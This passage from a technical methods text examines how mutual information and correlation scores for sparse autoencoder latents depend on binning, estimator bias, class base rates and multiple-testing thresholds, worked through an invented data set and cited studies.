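Mutual information doesn't indicate the direction of a relation. A latent that fires on 20 percent of class D and 98 percent of everything else is the main latent with firing and not firing swapped. Its correlation with D is −0.79, but its mutual information is the same 0.26 bits. A latent that never fired on D and always fired on other inputs would reach the full 0.469 bits.

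Such latents are unusual in a sparse autoencoder because they have to fire on most inputs. A latent that fires on 9.8 percent of inputs but never on class D gets only 0.016 bits. The missing sign more often causes misreadings with one-versus-rest labels. The main latent has 0.040 bits of mutual information with class A, but the relation is negative, which the score doesn't show. Printing $r$, or the two firing rates, next to each score is enough to keep readers from mistaking a negative relation for a positive one.

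Mutual information can detect relations of any shape. The table shows this for the graded latent (5.0 on 80 percent of class D, 0.5 on half of everything else) and the middle latent (1 on class D, 0 or 2 elsewhere), alongside the main latent.

| Latent | r | Two bins: zero, above zero | One bin per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.79 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Graded | 0.86 | 0.025 | 0.350 |
| Middle | 0.00 | 0.093 | 0.469 |

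The middle latent gets the highest possible score with one bin per value, but only a fifth of that with two bins. The main latent ranks first of the three with two bins and last with one bin per value, so it makes little sense to quote a latent's mutual information without saying how the activations were binned.

### Binning activations that are mostly zero

The two standard types of bin are quantile bins, which each hold the same number of inputs, and equal-width bins, which each cover the same range of activation. Magri and colleagues recommend quantile bins for continuous brain signals, because spreading the responses evenly maximizes their entropy for a given number of bins, and entropy is an upper bound on mutual information. They used six such bins for each of two frequencies in their simulations. Neither type works well for sparse autoencoder activations, which are mostly zero.

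The main latent is zero on 90.2 percent of inputs, so with ten quantile bins, the minimum and all nine inner edges (the 10th to 90th percentiles) are zero. Only the last edge, the maximum, differs, at 2.0. Software that merges equal edges is left with a single bin from 0 to 2.0, so it reports a mutual information of exactly 0 for one of the best matches in the data set, without an error message.

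The same happens to any latent that fires on fewer than one input in ten. With 100 quantile bins, the limit would be one in a hundred, but most latents in autoencoders as sparse as those of Templeton and colleagues fire less often than that.

Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. *Rules warp feature encoding in decision-making circuits* describes a few neurons that were silent in about half the trials and fired one to three times in the rest, so quantile binning could split their spike counts into at most two bins. The researchers used two bins for all neurons, partly to avoid dropping these, and got similar results with more bins.

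Merged edges are better than the common workaround, which ranks the activations first and breaks ties by their order in the table so that every bin gets its intended number of activations. If the table lists class A first and class E last, this workaround sorts the zeros into bins by class. A latent that never fires would then score 0.375 bits for class D, well above the main latent's real score. Breaking ties at random avoids this false match but spreads identical values over several bins for no benefit.

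Mutual information can even depend on how the software bins values that lie exactly on an edge. For the graded latent, ten quantile bins shrink to two after merging, with edges at 0, 0.5 and 5.0. Software that assigns edge values to the upper bin groups 0.5 with 5.0 and gives 0.025 bits, while software that assigns them to the lower bin groups 0.5 with 0 and gives 0.33 bits.

Equal-width bins work for the main latent because 0 and 2.0 fall at opposite ends of the range. If one input outside class D had an activation of 40, the bins would be 4 wide, and 0 and 2.0 would share the first one. Only the extreme input would be separate from the other 9,999, and the mutual information would drop to 0.00002 bits. The same extreme value reduced $r$ only from 0.79 to 0.65.

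Giving zero a bin of its own repairs both cases:

| Rule | Main latent | Main latent, with one value of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quantile bins, equal edges merged | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ten equal-width bins | 0.263 | 0.000 |
| Zero, above zero | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Zero, then nine equal-width bins above zero | 0.263 | 0.263 |

The choice of bins above zero matters less, but equal-width bins are still sensitive to outliers there. If a latent's ordinary activations ran from 0.5 to 5 and a single one reached 400, nine equal-width bins would put all the ordinary ones together. Quantile bins computed only from the inputs on which the latent fires are safer, since activations above zero rarely repeat exactly. Five quantile bins plus the zero bin is a sensible start for a latent with several hundred firings, but two bins in total are better for a latent with only twenty.

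Crowded bins also distort scores for latents that aren't sparse. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) tests this with an artificial representation in which every latent is a strictly increasing function of one factor. As the function became more curved, equal-width bins put more of the inputs into the middle bins, and many of the scores based on mutual information fell even though each latent still determined its factor.

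### Why unrelated variables get a positive score

More bins preserve more detail, but they also increase the bias of the plug-in estimate, which is too high on average. Even if a latent and a label are independent, the counts in a finite sample will differ slightly from the expected ones by chance, and these differences push the estimate above the true value of zero.

The size of the effect takes a few lines to derive. Let $\hat p_{xy}$ be the observed share of inputs in a cell, and let $e_{xy} = \hat p_x \hat p_y$ be the share one would expect from the row and column totals if the two variables were unrelated. Write $\hat p_{xy} = e_{xy}(1 + \delta_{xy})$, so that $\delta_{xy}$ is the relative deviation. The estimate becomes

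$$\hat I = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{x,y} e_{xy}\,(1+\delta_{xy})\ln(1+\delta_{xy})$$

For small deviations, $(1+\delta)\ln(1+\delta)$ is about $\delta + \delta^2/2$. The terms $e_{xy}\delta_{xy}$ add up to zero, because the observed and the expected shares both sum to one. Only the squares remain:

$$\hat I \approx \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_{x,y} e_{xy}\,\delta_{xy}^2 = \frac{\chi^2}{2N\ln 2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is Pearson's chi-square statistic for the table of counts. Squares can't cancel one another, which is why chance always pushes the estimate upward. For independent variables, the average of $\chi^2$ is close to its degrees of freedom, $(B-1)(K-1)$, so

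$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(B-1)(K-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With 20 bins, a yes/no label and 1,000 inputs, the upward bias in the mutual information estimate is 0.014 bits. With a ten-class label instead, the bias is 0.12 bits. With two bins, a yes/no label and the 10,000 inputs of the invented data set, it is 0.00007 bits and can be ignored.

Many real associations are no larger than a bias of 0.014 bits. For two yes/no variables, $\chi^2 = N\phi^2$, so a weak association carries about $\phi^2/(2\ln 2)$ bits, and 0.014 bits corresponds to a phi of 0.14. The bias also differs from latent to latent. With 20 bins and 1,000 inputs, a latent that is unrelated to the label and fills all 20 bins will average 0.014 bits. A sparse latent with a true phi of 0.12 that fills only two bins will average about 0.011 bits and rank below it.

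Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, simulated pairs of neurons and confirmed that the bias in estimates of the information a pair carries jointly shrank with more samples and grew with more bins. The bias also shrank as the true information rose, which the formula above can't capture because it assumes independent variables.

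### Where the approximation breaks down

The reason for that last result is that strong relations leave some cells permanently empty. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, derived a more general expression that allows for this. Let $B_y$ be the number of bins that inputs with label value $y$ can ever fall into, and $B$ the number of bins that any input can fall into. Then

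$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\sum_y B_y - B - (K-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

If inputs with each label value can fall in every bin, this reduces to the simpler formula, which Miller had worked out in 1955. The two formulas differ for the middle latent. With one bin per value, members of D can fall in one bin and all other inputs can fall in two, so the numerator is $1 + 2 - 3 - 1 = -1$, and the estimate is slightly too low. The simpler formula would give a numerator of $+2$. The negative sign is expected because the middle latent's mutual information equals the label's entropy, and entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low.

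Classes with very few members are another worry, since the derivation assumed small relative deviations, and a cell that should hold half an input can only hold zero, one or more. An exact calculation is possible for an unrelated latent that spreads 1,000 inputs evenly over 20 bins. The simple formula gives 0.0137 bits in every case:

| Class members among 1,000 inputs | Exact average in bits |
|---|---|
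| 10 | 0.0142 |
| 3 | 0.0085 |
| 1 | 0.0043 |

The formula is more accurate than one might expect for a class with ten members, but it overstates the bias threefold for a class with one. Using 20 bins for a class of ten would still be unwise. The label's entropy, which is the maximum possible score, is then only 0.081 bits, and an unrelated latent gets more than a sixth of that by chance.

When a label has many classes of similar size, the bias is about $(B-1)/(2n\ln 2)$ bits, with $B$ bins and $n$ inputs in each class. It therefore depends mainly on $n/B$, the number of inputs per class per bin. The bias is about 0.07 bits when this ratio is 10 and 0.007 bits when it is 100. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* gives the same ratio, trials per stimulus to possible responses, as the crucial parameter for whether a bias correction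 works.

### Correcting the estimate

The simplest correction is to subtract the expected bias, but it can be difficult to decide how many bins to count when computing it. Suppose a researcher uses 20 equal-width bins for the main latent on a sample of 1,000 inputs. The latent can only fill two of them, so the right amount to subtract is 0.0007 bits, whereas counting all 20 would subtract 0.014 bits.

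Counting only the occupied bins has the opposite flaw, because it can miss bins that more data would have filled. Panzeri and Treves therefore estimate how many bins are reachable for each label value. They choose the number for which the expected count of occupied bins matches the observed count. They point out that subtracting the average score obtained with shuffled labels, a seemingly easier alternative, can remove too much because shuffling fills cells that are truly empty.

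Magri and colleagues also offer a correction that needs no formula for the bias. It computes the mutual information on all the data, on halves and on quarters, and averages the results for each size. It then fits a parabola in $1/N$ through the three values and extends it to $1/N = 0$, which corresponds to infinite data. For thousands of latents this takes several times as much computation, but counting is so fast that the extra time seldom matters.

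A correction removes the average error in the scores, but not their random scatter or the loss of detail from coarse bins. To reduce that loss, Panzeri and Treves suggest increasing the number of bins step by step until the corrected estimate stops changing much. With a small sample, the estimate may keep changing, and the number of bins is then a compromise between lost detail and bias.

### Estimating without bins

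One can also avoid bins altogether. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, designed an estimator for exactly this combination of a label and a continuous number. For each input $i$, it looks only at inputs with the same label and finds the distance to the $k$-th closest activation. It then counts all inputs within that distance, whatever their label, and calls this count $m_i$. If the activation says a lot about the label, the nearby inputs mostly share it and $m_i$ is close to $k$. If the two are unrelated, inputs with other labels are mixed in and $m_i$ is much larger. The estimate in nats is

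$$\hat I = \psi(N) + \psi(k) - \langle\psi(N_i)\rangle - \langle\psi(m_i)\rangle$$

where $N_i$ is the number of inputs with the same label as $i$, the angle brackets are averages over all inputs, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which for large numbers is almost the natural logarithm.

Ross compared the nearest-neighbour estimate with quantile binning on two artificial distributions for which he could calculate the true value. One had flat-topped blocks of activation for each of three label values, and the other had bell curves. From each distribution, he drew 100 data sets of 400 points and 100 of 10,000 points. The nearest-neighbour estimate was good for any small $k$, and he suggests $k = 3$. Binning was accurate only at a particular bin size, which differed between the distributions. With 10,000 points, the best bins held about 100 points for the blocks (about 100 bins) and about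 600 for the bell curves (about 17 bins). The two kinds of data set had the same size and label shares, so a researcher could not have chosen the right bin size from such simple properties of the data.

He concludes that nearest neighbours should be the method of choice. That is convincing for data like his, where no two activations are equal, but a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of equal activations. The third-closest activation to a silent input is also zero, so the distance to it is zero, and all the other silent inputs lie within that distance. Mutual information can't be negative, but applying the formula literally to the main latent and class D with $k = 3$ gives about −11 bits.

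The Python library scikit-learn breaks ties by adding tiny random noise to the activations, and it reports negative estimates as zero. The noise puts the silent inputs in a random order, so the neighbours of each one are a random sample of the others. This gives roughly the right answer, with a small error that depends on the random seed. This approach fails when fewer than $k+1$ members of a class fire. The main latent fires on only two members of class E, so the third neighbour of either one is a silent input, and the count includes inputs unrelated to the firing.

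A cleaner way is to treat silence and strength separately. Let $F$ record whether the latent fires. Since the activation is constant when the latent is silent, the mutual information splits exactly into two parts:

$$I(X;Y) = I(F;Y) + q\;I(X;Y \mid \text{fires})$$

The first part needs just the two-bin count. Ross's estimator can compute the second part using only the inputs on which the latent fires, where ties are rare. The main latent's activation is 2.0 whenever it fires, so its strength adds nothing and the whole score comes from the first part. For the graded latent, the two parts are 0.025 and $0.53 \times 0.612 = 0.324$ bits, so nearly all of its information about class D comes from how strongly it fires.

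### Whether the ranking survives other bins

Research on disentanglement, where the mutual information gap comes from, has the most direct tests of how binning changes results.

*Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) varies the number of bins for two such scores. One, a version of the gap, was low with few bins. The other, which also includes the joint entropy of latent and factor, kept rising as bins were added. The paper concludes that the scores can rank models once the number of bins is fixed. Fixing the number makes the scores comparable, but a different number might rank the models differently. Among the three invented latents, the main one ranks first with two bins and last with one bin per value.

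*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that the effect of using more bins varied between two artificial experiments. More bins made the paper's scores less sensitive to correlations between factors in the first experiment, and made one of the scores more sensitive to irrelevant content in the latents in the second. The scores still behaved as the theory required in both.

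The evidence mostly favors bin-free versions. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) reports that the binning strategy strongly affects scores of this kind, while a nearest-neighbour version is robust to the choice of $k$. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) computed the gap with both methods on increasingly nonlinear representations. The nearest-neighbour version stayed more stable up to moderate curvature, then declined gradually.

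There is no agreed procedure for setting the number of bins, as *Measuring Disentanglement* notes. With the plug-in estimate, a single bin gives zero mutual information, as it did for the main latent. Bins so narrow that each holds one input give the full entropy of the label, even when the latent is pure noise. Ross describes the same two limits. *Measuring Disentanglement* reverses them, claiming that one bin gives the maximum mutual information and that very narrow bins make it look low.

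All these tests used representations whose latents are rarely or never exactly zero, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect for sparse latents. Researchers have to check that on their own data. A report of mutual information scores should state the number of bins, how the edges were placed, whether zero had its own bin, and whether the scores were corrected for bias. Researchers should also repeat the whole screen with at least two other choices. For sparse latents, a good set is two bins, a zero bin plus five quantile bins of the firing inputs, and the split estimate with nearest neighbours.

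Rankings are the better comparison to publish, since the scores will change with the binning. A report might state how many of the 50 highest-scoring pairs stay in the top 50 under every binning choice, and list the ones that drop out. If a pair ranks high only when activation strength is included, its latent may be a graded or middle latent, and a histogram will show whether it is. If the latent fires rarely and the histogram shows no clear pattern, the high rank is probably an artifact of the binning.

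## How rare and common classes change both scores

The main latent has a correlation of 0.79 and 0.26 bits of mutual information with class D, which makes up 10 percent of the inputs. Both scores depend on that share. A latent that responded the same way to a class that made up 1 percent of the inputs would get much lower scores, and a screen with one fixed cut-off could easily miss it.

### The same behavior at three class sizes

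Suppose three latents, one each for classes A, D and E, fire on 80 percent of their class and 2 percent of all other inputs. The latent for class D is the main latent.

| Class | Share | Firings on members | Firings on others | Precision | r | MI in bits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 3,200 | 120 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| D | 10% | 800 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
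| E | 1% | 80 | 198 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.036 | 0.89 |

For class E, the firing rate is $q = 0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0278$. The formulas for phi and for mutual information with two bins then give

$$r = 0.78\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{0.0278 \times 0.9722}} = 0.47$$

$$I = h(0.0278) - 0.01\,h(0.80) - 0.99\,h(0.02) = 0.183 - 0.007 - 0.140 = 0.036$$

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate because it compares one random member with one random non-member. The member has the higher activation if it fires and the non-member doesn't, which has probability $0.80 \times 0.98 = 0.784$. They tie if both fire or both are silent, which has probability $0.016 + 0.196 = 0.212$, and ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore $0.784 + 0.106 = 0.89$.

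The correlation falls because 2 percent of 9,900 inputs is 198, more than twice the 80 correct firings. Rewriting phi in terms of precision and recall makes this explicit:

$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}} - \sqrt{pq}}{\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

When the class and the latent are both rare, $p$ and $q$ are close to zero and phi is roughly the geometric mean of precision and recall. For class E, this approximation gives 0.48, and the exact value is 0.47. A latent with the same hit rate on E would need a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent instead of 2 percent to match the main latent's precision of 0.82.

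$r$ also falls unevenly as the class gets rarer. With these hit and false-alarm rates, it stays between 0.79 and 0.82 for class shares from 10 to 50 percent, and peaks at about 25 percent. It drops steeply only when false alarms become as numerous as hits, at a class share of 2.4 percent.

Dividing the labels more finely therefore affects the scores too. If annotators split class D into ten equal subclasses and the main latent fired on 80 percent of each, its correlation with any one subclass would be only 0.24, even though the latent had not changed.

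### The largest correlation that two rates allow

The base rate and the firing rate together put an upper limit on phi. Let $J$ be the share of inputs that belong to the class and make the latent fire. Then

$$\phi = \frac{J - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

$J$ can't be larger than $p$ or $q$. If the latent fires less often than the class occurs, the best case puts every firing inside the class, so $J = q$ and

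$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

If the latent fires more often than the class occurs, the best case is $J = p$, and $p$ and $q$ are swapped in the formula. The limit is 1 only when the two rates are equal.

| Firing rate | Class E (1%) | Class D (10%) | Class A (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

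Common classes therefore limit how high sparse latents can score. A latent that fires on 1 percent of inputs can't have a correlation above 0.12 with class A, even if every firing is correct. In the film recommender of Klenitskiy and colleagues, Drama makes up 47 percent of the rows, and its top latent fires on 37 percent of those Drama rows. With that hit rate and no false alarms, the correlation would be 0.49, so the reported 0.32 is better than it looks.

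When the latent fires less often than the class occurs, the same limit applies to raw $r$, because uneven firing strengths can only lower the score. When the latent fires more often than the class occurs, raw $r$ can exceed the limit. The graded latent fires on 53 percent of inputs, which limits its phi with class D to 0.31, but its raw $r$ is 0.86 because it fires very weakly outside the class.

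Two very different latents can also end up with the same score. Suppose a narrow latent fires on a tenth of class D and nowhere else, and a broad latent fires on all of class E and on nine times as many non-members:

| | Narrow latent, class D | Broad latent, class E |
|---|---|---|
| Firings on members | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Firings on others | 0 of 9,000 | 900 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.10 |
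| Recall | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| r | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| MI in bits | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Both latents have reached the maximum phi for their rates. The narrow latent may respond to one kind of class D input, and the broad one to something that every member of E shares with many other inputs. Swapping latent and label turns one table of counts into the other, so any score that treats latent and label symmetrically will be equal for the two cases. Mutual information is therefore equal for both, and so is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.18.

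Dividing phi by its maximum would remove the limit, but both of these latents would then score 1.00. So would a latent that fired on only one input, if that input belonged to the class.

### The entropy limit on mutual information

Mutual information has a limit of its own, the label's entropy, which is much lower for rare classes:

| Class | Share | Largest possible MI in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.97 |
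| D | 10% | 0.47 |
| E | 1% | 0.081 |

A cut-off of 0.1 bits would therefore exclude even a perfect detector of class E, but it would admit a latent that fired on half of class A and 15 percent of everything else. That latent scores 0.103 bits, although nearly a third of its firings are outside class A.

When the latent is split into two bins, its entropy also limits the mutual information. If either the class or the latent covers less than about 1.3 percent of inputs, the score can't reach 0.1 bits. Many latents in a large sparse autoencoder fire far less often than that, so a 0.1-bit cut-off would remove most of them, however well they match a label.

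### Whether the class share should count

Researchers disagree about whether this dependence on class frequency is a defect. Klenitskiy and colleagues consider it useful. They report that correlation reflected the quality of a match better than AUROC did, because AUROC ignores class imbalance and "may favor features with low precision". They don't describe an experiment on this point, but a simple example shows the problem. A latent that fires on 60 of the 100 members of E and on 10 other inputs has a precision of 0.86. Its $r$ is 0.71, far above the 0.30 of the broad latent, which has 900 false alarms. But its AUROC is 0.80, so AUROC would rank it below the broad latent.

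The published numbers include a similar case. The top latents for Film-Noir and Romance have nearly the same AUROC (0.711 and 0.715) and similar hit rates (0.46 and 0.48), but film noir makes up 1.1 percent of the rows and romance 17.5 percent. If each latent fires at least as strongly on rows in its genre as on other rows, its hit rate and AUROC limit its false-alarm rate to a range. Combined with the genre's frequency, that range gives a precision of 8 to 13 percent for Film-Noir and 51 to 67 percent for Romance, a difference that AUROC doesn't reflect.

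The two correlations are also nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.41. If we recorded only whether the Film-Noir latent fired, its correlation would be at most about 0.23, so the rest must come from how strongly it fires. Its strongest activations are probably concentrated on film noir, and a higher threshold would make it much more precise. AUROC barely reflects this either.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give more systematic evidence for the same side. They ran two checks on 18 ways of scoring how well a concept describes a neuron or other unit. One check removes half of the concept's labels at random, as if someone had described a cat neuron as a "black cat" neuron. The other adds random labels until there are twice as many, as if the description had been "animal". A reliable score should fall in both checks. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on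 a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of units in each check.

Pearson correlation, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve all passed, but AUROC failed. Oikarinen and colleagues tried AUROC in two directions, and the one that treats the activation as the prediction and the label as the truth appears to be what they call "Inverse AUC". When they removed half the labels, Inverse AUC fell for only 53 percent of real units, and the difference in mean activation fell for 60 percent. They attribute most of the failures to class imbalance, because the failing scores barely changed when a concept was rare.

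If half of class E's labels disappear, a perfect detector's correlation with the labels drops from 1 to 0.71, and its mutual information drops from 0.081 to 0.035 bits. Its AUROC only drops from 1 to 0.9975, because the 50 inputs that now count as false alarms are a tiny fraction of the 9,950 inputs labeled as non-members.

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct concept was known, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They scored every pairing of unit and concept and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On a summary scale where 1 is perfect, correlation got 0.88, the best result, and the two versions of AUROC got 0.77 and 0.76. The test ranks all concepts in one list, so it favors measures whose scores are comparable across concepts. But image collections such as ImageNet have classes of similar size, so the test may not show much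 about how well a measure compares a class that makes up 40 percent of the examples with one that makes up 1 percent.

The case for scores that ignore the base rate has a long history in psychology. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, compared $r$ with $d$, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The two are related by

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + \dfrac{1}{p(1-p)}}}$$

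A $d$ of 0.80, which psychologists conventionally call large, corresponds to an $r$ of 0.37 when the groups are equal in size and 0.11 when one group makes up 2 percent of the total. Tests for dementia have an average $d$ of 1.87, which gives an $r$ of 0.68 if half of the people tested have dementia, but 0.30 if 3 percent do, the rate among people over 65.

McGrath and Meyer also describe a case in which merging two groups gave a higher $r$ than either group alone. Researchers asked students to fake mental illness in one of two ways and compared their questionnaire scores with those of 432 psychiatric patients. Averaged over eight indicators of faking, $r$ was 0.39 for one group of students, 0.49 for the other and 0.54 for both together. The last value was highest because the merged group was a larger share of the sample. The corresponding values of $d$ were 1.98, 2.39 and 2.20, with the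 merged group in between, as one would expect. Merging the ten subclasses of class D would raise $r$ for the main latent in the same way.

The correlation and $d$ are useful for different purposes. The correlation measures how well one variable predicts the other in a population with a given mix of groups. For example, the correlation between smoking and lung cancer is only about 0.10, although smokers have about 11 times the risk, because most smokers never get the disease. The statistic $d$ measures how much two groups differ, and it suits comparisons between studies whose group sizes differ for incidental reasons.

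For latents, we can similarly ask how reliably a firing indicates the class in data like these, or how differently the latent behaves on members and non-members. The first question calls for $r$ or precision, and the second for a score that doesn't depend on the base rate, such as AUROC. The first seems more important for naming a latent, because the label "E latent" would be wrong for nine out of ten of the broad latent's firings.

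That argument works only if the class's share of the data reflects how common the class really is. In many labelled data sets, a class makes up 10 percent because someone collected 1,000 examples of it. A precision of 0.82 then depends on the makeup of the data set as much as on the latent, and comparing $r$ between two such data sets could mislead.

Within a single class column, the base rate is fixed, so $r$ and $d$ always rank features in the same order, as McGrath and Meyer point out. AUROC can rank them differently, as it did for class E.

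### Balancing the classes

One repair is to give members and non-members equal weight, as Morise does. The two-bin formula for mutual information then becomes

$$I_{\text{bal}} = h\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) - \frac{h(a) + h(b)}{2}$$

Here $a$ is the hit rate and $b$ the false-alarm rate. The three latents from the start of the section now all get 0.54 bits, and a perfect detector of any class gets exactly 1 bit. Morise notes that this quantity equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the latent's two firing distributions, which is the entropy of their equal mixture minus the average of their separate entropies. It is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap. The equality also holds with more than two bins, where each distribution gives the share of a group that falls in each bin.

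A balanced $r$ works the same way. It is 0.79 for all three latents, and it happens to match the original score for class D because $r$ changes little in that range.

Balancing discards the information about precision that Klenitskiy and colleagues wanted to keep. Nine in ten of the broad latent's firings are wrong, yet it gets 0.77 balanced bits, well above the main latent's 0.54. Balanced mutual information also does badly on the missing-labels check, because removing half the labels lowers the score of the perfect detector of E only from 1 to 0.98 bits.

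The method of balancing also matters. The simplest is to keep all 100 members of E and a random 100 of the 9,900 non-members, but this estimates the false-alarm rate from only 100 inputs. A latent with a true false-alarm rate of 2 percent would show no false alarms in 13 percent of such samples. Weighting avoids this problem because it uses every input. Copying the members until they match the non-members in number gives the same scores as weighting, but software will then count the copies as independent observations and report p-values that are far too small.

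Selecting inputs by activation is riskier. Some evaluations of neuron descriptions take half their inputs from those that activate the unit most and choose the other half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation passed the extra-labels check with uniform samples but failed it with this sampling. The sample underrepresents inputs that don't activate the unit, so members of the concept that the unit misses have little effect on the score.

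A different scheme gives all five classes equal weight, 20 percent each. It also balances the classes inside "the rest", which helps separate the main latent from the one in the first section that fires the same way but also on every member of E. In the original data, that second latent's correlation with D is 0.74, close to the main latent's 0.79. With five equal classes, its correlation drops to 0.44 because E now counts as much as A, while the main latent's is 0.82.

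### Moving a correlation to another class share

A less drastic option is to recompute $r$ for a realistic base rate. McGrath and Meyer recommend this when a study's mix differs from the one of interest, and suggest inserting the new base rate into the formula that links $r$ and $d$. This can give the wrong $r$ for sparse latents because it assumes that $d$ stays the same, which requires activations to vary equally within both groups. The main latent's standard deviation is 0.80 among members of D and 0.28 among non-members, so the pooled standard deviation depends on the mix. Its $d$ is 4.3 at a class share of 10 percent and would be 2.8 at 40 percent and 5.4 at 1 percent.

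Carrying the 4.3 over to a class of 1 percent predicts an $r$ of 0.39, when the correct value is 0.47. The calculation is exact if it starts from the group means $M_1$ and $M_0$ and the variances within each group, $v_1$ and $v_0$:

$$r = \frac{(M_1 - M_0)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{p\,v_1 + (1-p)\,v_0 + p(1-p)(M_1-M_0)^2}}$$

These four numbers are enough to calculate a latent's correlation at any class share, assuming the latent responds to members and non-members in the new data as it did in the original data. That assumption may fail if the new data contain different kinds of non-members.

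### Dividing by entropy, and reporting two numbers

Mutual information divided by the label's entropy is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the latent removes. The mutual information gap uses the same division. Dividing by entropy gives every class a maximum of 1, so the perfect detector of E is no longer excluded. The score still depends on class size, though. The latents for A and D both get 0.56, but the one for E gets 0.45.

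The table compares this score with the balanced one and with precision and recall:

| Latent and class | MI / entropy | Balanced MI in bits | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 2%, class A | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 80% and 2%, class D | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 80% and 2%, class E | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Narrow, class D | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Broad, class E | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

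Dividing mutual information by the label's entropy breaks the tie between the narrow and the broad latent, but it favors the broad one by a factor of six because a rare class has low entropy. A researcher who wanted latents with few false alarms would get the wrong one. The division also inflates chance scores, most of all for the rarest classes.

Precision and recall together describe these five cases most clearly, and most readers can interpret them without explanation. Some papers swap the two terms. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the activation, so their "recall" is precision when the latent is scored as a detector of the concept.

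Precision and recall together don't define a ranking, so sorting 20,480 pairs still requires a single score. The correlation $r$ is a reasonable choice, with precision, recall and the base rate printed next to it. Precision and recall also require a threshold for what counts as firing. Zero is the natural choice, but it undervalues latents like the one for Film-Noir, whose weak firings are mostly noise. Giving precision at two or three thresholds would solve this but would make the table wider.

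### A benchmark with one percent positives

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well concept detectors work when positives become rare. They had a language model write texts that did or didn't express a given concept, then used detectors on the internal activations of two Gemma 2 models to tell the texts apart. They tested 500 concepts for each of four layers. The detectors included single latents from sparse autoencoders and methods trained on labelled examples.

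With balanced data, latents chosen by their existing text descriptions had a mean AUROC of 0.70. Choosing the latent with the highest AUROC on 144 labelled training examples raised this to 0.92, and using the difference between the mean activations of positive and negative examples gave 0.94. Much of the gap therefore came from choosing the wrong latent for the concept.

Wu and colleagues then added 3,600 negative examples, which lowered the share of positives from 50 percent to about 1 percent, and compared F1 scores in the two settings. The methods' ranking changed little. Latents did poorly despite being sparse, and two methods based on principal components also got substantially worse.

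The stable order supports comparisons between methods, but it is weaker evidence of how well a given detector performs when positives are rare, because the threshold was chosen to maximise F1. A detector can then use a higher threshold when negatives are numerous, which hides part of the loss. At a fixed threshold, a latent with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 would fall from an F1 of 0.88 on balanced data to 0.42 when only 1 percent of examples are positive.

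Even with this result, balanced examples may not be enough for choosing a latent. The training sets had 72 negatives per concept, and a latent that fires on 2 percent of unrelated texts has a 23 percent chance of not firing on any of the 72. It would then appear to have no false alarms, although more than two thirds of its firings would be wrong at a base rate of 1 percent.

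## Choosing a threshold for calling a feature interpretable

Naming a latent after a class takes two things: the match has to be more than chance, and it has to be close enough for the name to be useful. Researchers often set one cut-off on a score to cover both, but a pair can meet either condition without the other, as these four pairs from the invented data set show:

| Latent and class | r | Could it be chance? | Precision | Recall |
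|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent, D | 0.79 | No | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Fires on 14.3% of D and 9.3% of the rest | 0.05 | No | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Narrow latent (fires on a tenth of D only) | 0.30 | No | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Fires once, on a member of E | 0.10 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The latent in the second row has a real relation to class D, but 85 percent of its firings are on inputs outside that class, so "D latent" would be a bad name for it. The latent in the last row has twice the correlation, but it may be unrelated to E.

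### Correcting for 20,480 tests

With 4,096 latents and five classes, a researcher tests 20,480 pairs. If no latent had any relation to any class, about 1,024 pairs would still have a p-value below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false match at 5 percent, each pair needs a p-value below $0.05/20{,}480 = 2.4 \times 10^{-6}$, which corresponds to a $t$ of about 4.7. Solving the formula for $t$ from the section on the point-biserial correlation for $r$ gives the cut-off:

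$$r_{\text{cut}} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

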